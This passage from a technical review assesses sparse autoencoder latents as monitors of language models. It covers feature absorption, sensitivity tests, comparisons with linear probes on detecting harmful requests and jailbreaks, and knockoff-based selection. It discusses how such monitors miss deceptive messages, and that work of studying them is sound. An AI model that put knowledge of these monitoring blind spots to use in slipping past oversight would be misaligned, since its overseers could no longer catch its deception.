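Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They measured it as the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but on which the letter latents don't fire and one other latent carries most of the information about the letter. This probably underestimates the problem, since it leaves out cases where several latents carry that information or the letter latent fires weakly.

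### Training against absorption

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the incentive by adding a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. The penalty pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. For each latent in the pair, it takes the square root of the sum of the latent's squared values over the batch, then adds the two results.

In a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies above, the general feature occurs 25 times, five of them together with the specific one. With separate latents, the two square roots are $\sqrt{25}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, which add up to 7.24. With full absorption and decoder directions of length one, the general latent fires 20 times at 1 and the specific one five times at $\sqrt{2}$. The sum is $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10}$, or 7.63, so absorption now receives the larger penalty. The penalty is also multiplied by the squared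 similarity of the two decoder directions, which is 0 for the separate latents and 0.5 for the absorbed ones.

The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using five seeds for each design. The orthogonal SAE in the table has a simpler penalty on similar decoder directions.

| SAE design | Absorption rate | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.931 |
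| Orthogonal | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.930 |
| BatchTopK with the new penalty | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.931 |

The new penalty cut absorption by about two thirds, but its advantage over the orthogonal SAE is small and could be due to chance. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. Jin and colleagues prefer their own method because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, but the two methods scored almost the same (0.960 and 0.963) on how well the language model's predictions survive the reconstruction. A monitor doesn't use the reconstruction, so on these results Matryoshka SAEs look like the better choice for monitoring.

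The explanation scores are nearly identical, even though the absorption rate varies by a factor of five. Someone choosing among these four designs by explanation score would have no reason to avoid the one with the most absorption. But the two columns don't describe the same latents, because the absorption rate covers only first letters and the explanation score is an average over a sample of 128 latents. It's also unclear how much absorption affects concepts such as deception, for which nobody has labels as good as those for spelling.

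### Testing whether a latent fires on similar texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for missed cases. They collected 15 short passages on which a latent fires and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires. Like the intruder test, this test doesn't use a description of the latent. In early trials, adding descriptions made the generated passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

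When the test was applied to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of the latents tested did well. But among the 1,347 with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may be due to chance, since a latent that fires on 80% of such passages would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the 23. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24.

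Larger dictionaries had less sensitive latents, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after controlling for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. SAEs with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity. Absorption would produce both trends, although the study doesn't show that it caused them.

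A low score could also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable passages. To check this, human annotators compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. This is good evidence that the latents missed relevant text, though the check covered only latents with high explanation scores.

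The test left out many latents, though. Tian and colleagues required each latent to have at least 15 examples in two million tokens, and at least 90% of those examples had to still activate it after being shortened. Of 10,000 latents sampled from the largest SAE, only 2,061 remained. The test would probably have excluded a latent for a rare behaviour.

High sensitivity also doesn't imply high recall. Suppose the 40 messages from the opening example are all false promises of a refund, while the 160 missed ones contain other lies. A language model that sees only the refund messages will write more false refund promises, and the latent may fire on every one. If it does, its sensitivity will be 1, but its recall will still be 0.2. The test can therefore give a good reason to reject a latent, but it can't show that a latent covers the whole concept.

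### What a few labelled cases can add

Researchers can estimate recall directly from labelled cases. Given 20 deceptive messages, a latent with a recall of 0.2 will fire on about four, and one with a recall of 0.9 will fire on about 18. The first has only a 0.3% chance of firing on ten or more, so 20 cases are enough to tell these two apart.

The cases used to measure recall have to come from somewhere other than the latent's own alerts. All 40 alerts in the opening example are correct, and a developer who used them as the test set would measure a recall of 100%. A developer who read messages at random would have to read about 10,000 to find 20 deceptive ones.

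A developer who has labels can also skip the SAE and train a linear probe directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE detectors with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, using 113 datasets. The SAE detectors used sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. Peng and colleagues cite this comparison in their argument for using latents mainly for discovery.

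The researchers picked the best detector for each dataset on separate validation data, once with SAE detectors among the options and once without them. Reporting the best test score from many detectors would have favoured whichever group had more versions. With plenty of labels, adding the SAE detectors slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them made no meaningful difference with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes.

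Two other tests compared an SAE detector directly with a linear probe, because the validation data would have been misleading. The SAE detector had no advantage when the researchers gave some training examples the wrong label. It often did worse when the test examples were a different kind of text from the training examples.

In one of those tests, a latent described as firing on "mentions of living rooms" had an area under the curve of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A labelled French test set exposed this failure, which more English labels would not have done.

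Most of these detectors read only the last token of each text, whereas a monitor often uses a latent's highest value anywhere in a transcript. On last tokens, SAE detectors beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets, but the baseline still saw only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the baseline gained a probe that learns which tokens to read, and both methods could use either their last-token or all-token version.

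In one exception, a latent that fired on ungrammatical text didn't match some labels in a standard grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled examples, the latent did better than detectors trained on the labels, which makes sense because a latent learned without labels can't learn the labels' mistakes. But an ordinary linear probe also helped to find the errors, so the SAE wasn't necessary for that.

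### Detecting harmful requests and personal data

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar comparison in March 2025 on a task much closer to monitoring. Their detectors had to recognise whether a user's request was harmful, even when it came with a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's safety training). The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

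The linear probe had an area under the curve of about 0.999 on the new data. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 latents fit the training data but transferred less well than the probe to the new jailbreaks. The team had expected them to transfer better, because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

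Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also think harmful intent might not be one concept in the model, or a simple combination of a few, in which case even a perfect SAE might have no small set of latents for it. These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

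Even the linear probe would need care in use. If 200 of 100,000 messages were harmful, an area under the curve of 0.999 would mean that, on average, about 100 harmless messages ranked above each harmful one. The comparison also slightly understates what SAEs contributed, because the team had used latents to clean the training data. Through a latent for question marks, the team found that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without the cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks.

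The best counterevidence comes from the Rakuten system for detecting personal data, which Mallagundla and Patel cite in favour of latents. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the developers couldn't train on customers' private messages, so they trained on artificial ones in English and Japanese. On real messages, the SAE detector had higher recall than detectors that read the activations directly, including ones that learned which tokens to read. Compared with a smaller language model trained specifically for the task, it did as well on one measure of recall and worse on another.

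Goodfire, an interpretability company that helped build the system, suggests several explanations for the difference from earlier results. Its detector judged single tokens instead of whole messages, many of the texts were Japanese, and the shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger than in other studies. Its SAE also had only eight latents per activation entry. This last explanation fits Tian and colleagues' finding that smaller dictionaries have more sensitive latents.

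The Rakuten detector doesn't depend on any single latent having high recall, because it is a classifier that can draw on the whole dictionary. If a specific latent has absorbed some addresses or names, the classifier can learn to use that latent as well. But it needs labels to do so, even if they are artificial, so its success isn't evidence that someone could have picked one good latent without labels.

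More recent work suggests that poor selection explains some of the earlier disappointing results with latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents that matched the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and that had a clear effect on the model's output. These latents steered the model far better than an influential earlier benchmark had reported, though still not as well as prompting did. The study measured steering, so it doesn't overturn the results on detection.

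Their matching score could also be useful for monitors, because it corrects for how common a property is in the labelled data:

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi\,(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases. $\pi$ is the share of positive cases in the labelled data, and $\pi_0$ is the share to correct for, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to one in 1,000. If a tenth of the labelled posts have a tag, each false alarm then counts as much as 111 missed cases.

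With this setting, a latent that catches 20% of cases without any false alarms scores 0.33. A latent that catches 90% of cases but fires on 1% of the other posts scores 0.15. An operator with few reviewers might well prefer the first latent. But if a missed case could be catastrophic, the wrong latent would score higher, even with perfect labels.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

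Testing many latents against a label also produces false matches. At the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 of 32,768 latents will pass even if none is related to the label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) proposes using knockoffs to limit these false discoveries.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but add no information about the label. A single classifier is then trained on the originals and copies together, and each latent gets the score

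$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight for the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight for the copy. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of latents with scores below $-t$ is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many useless ones score above $t$. The method uses the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

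This limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, on average over repeated experiments.

Enkhbayar tested 512 latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and the method selected 129 of them. The guarantee is only approximate because the copies follow a normal distribution, while real latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The other 383 latents may still contain information about sentiment, since a latent can fail the test when another one carries the same information.

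For a monitor, the bigger limitation is that the method controls false discoveries but not missed cases. The latent from the opening example has a real connection to deception, so selecting it would not count as an error. It might not be tested at all, because Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, and this one fires on 40 of 100,000 messages. The method also needs more labelled examples than latents, but 4,096 randomly chosen messages would include only about eight deceptive ones.
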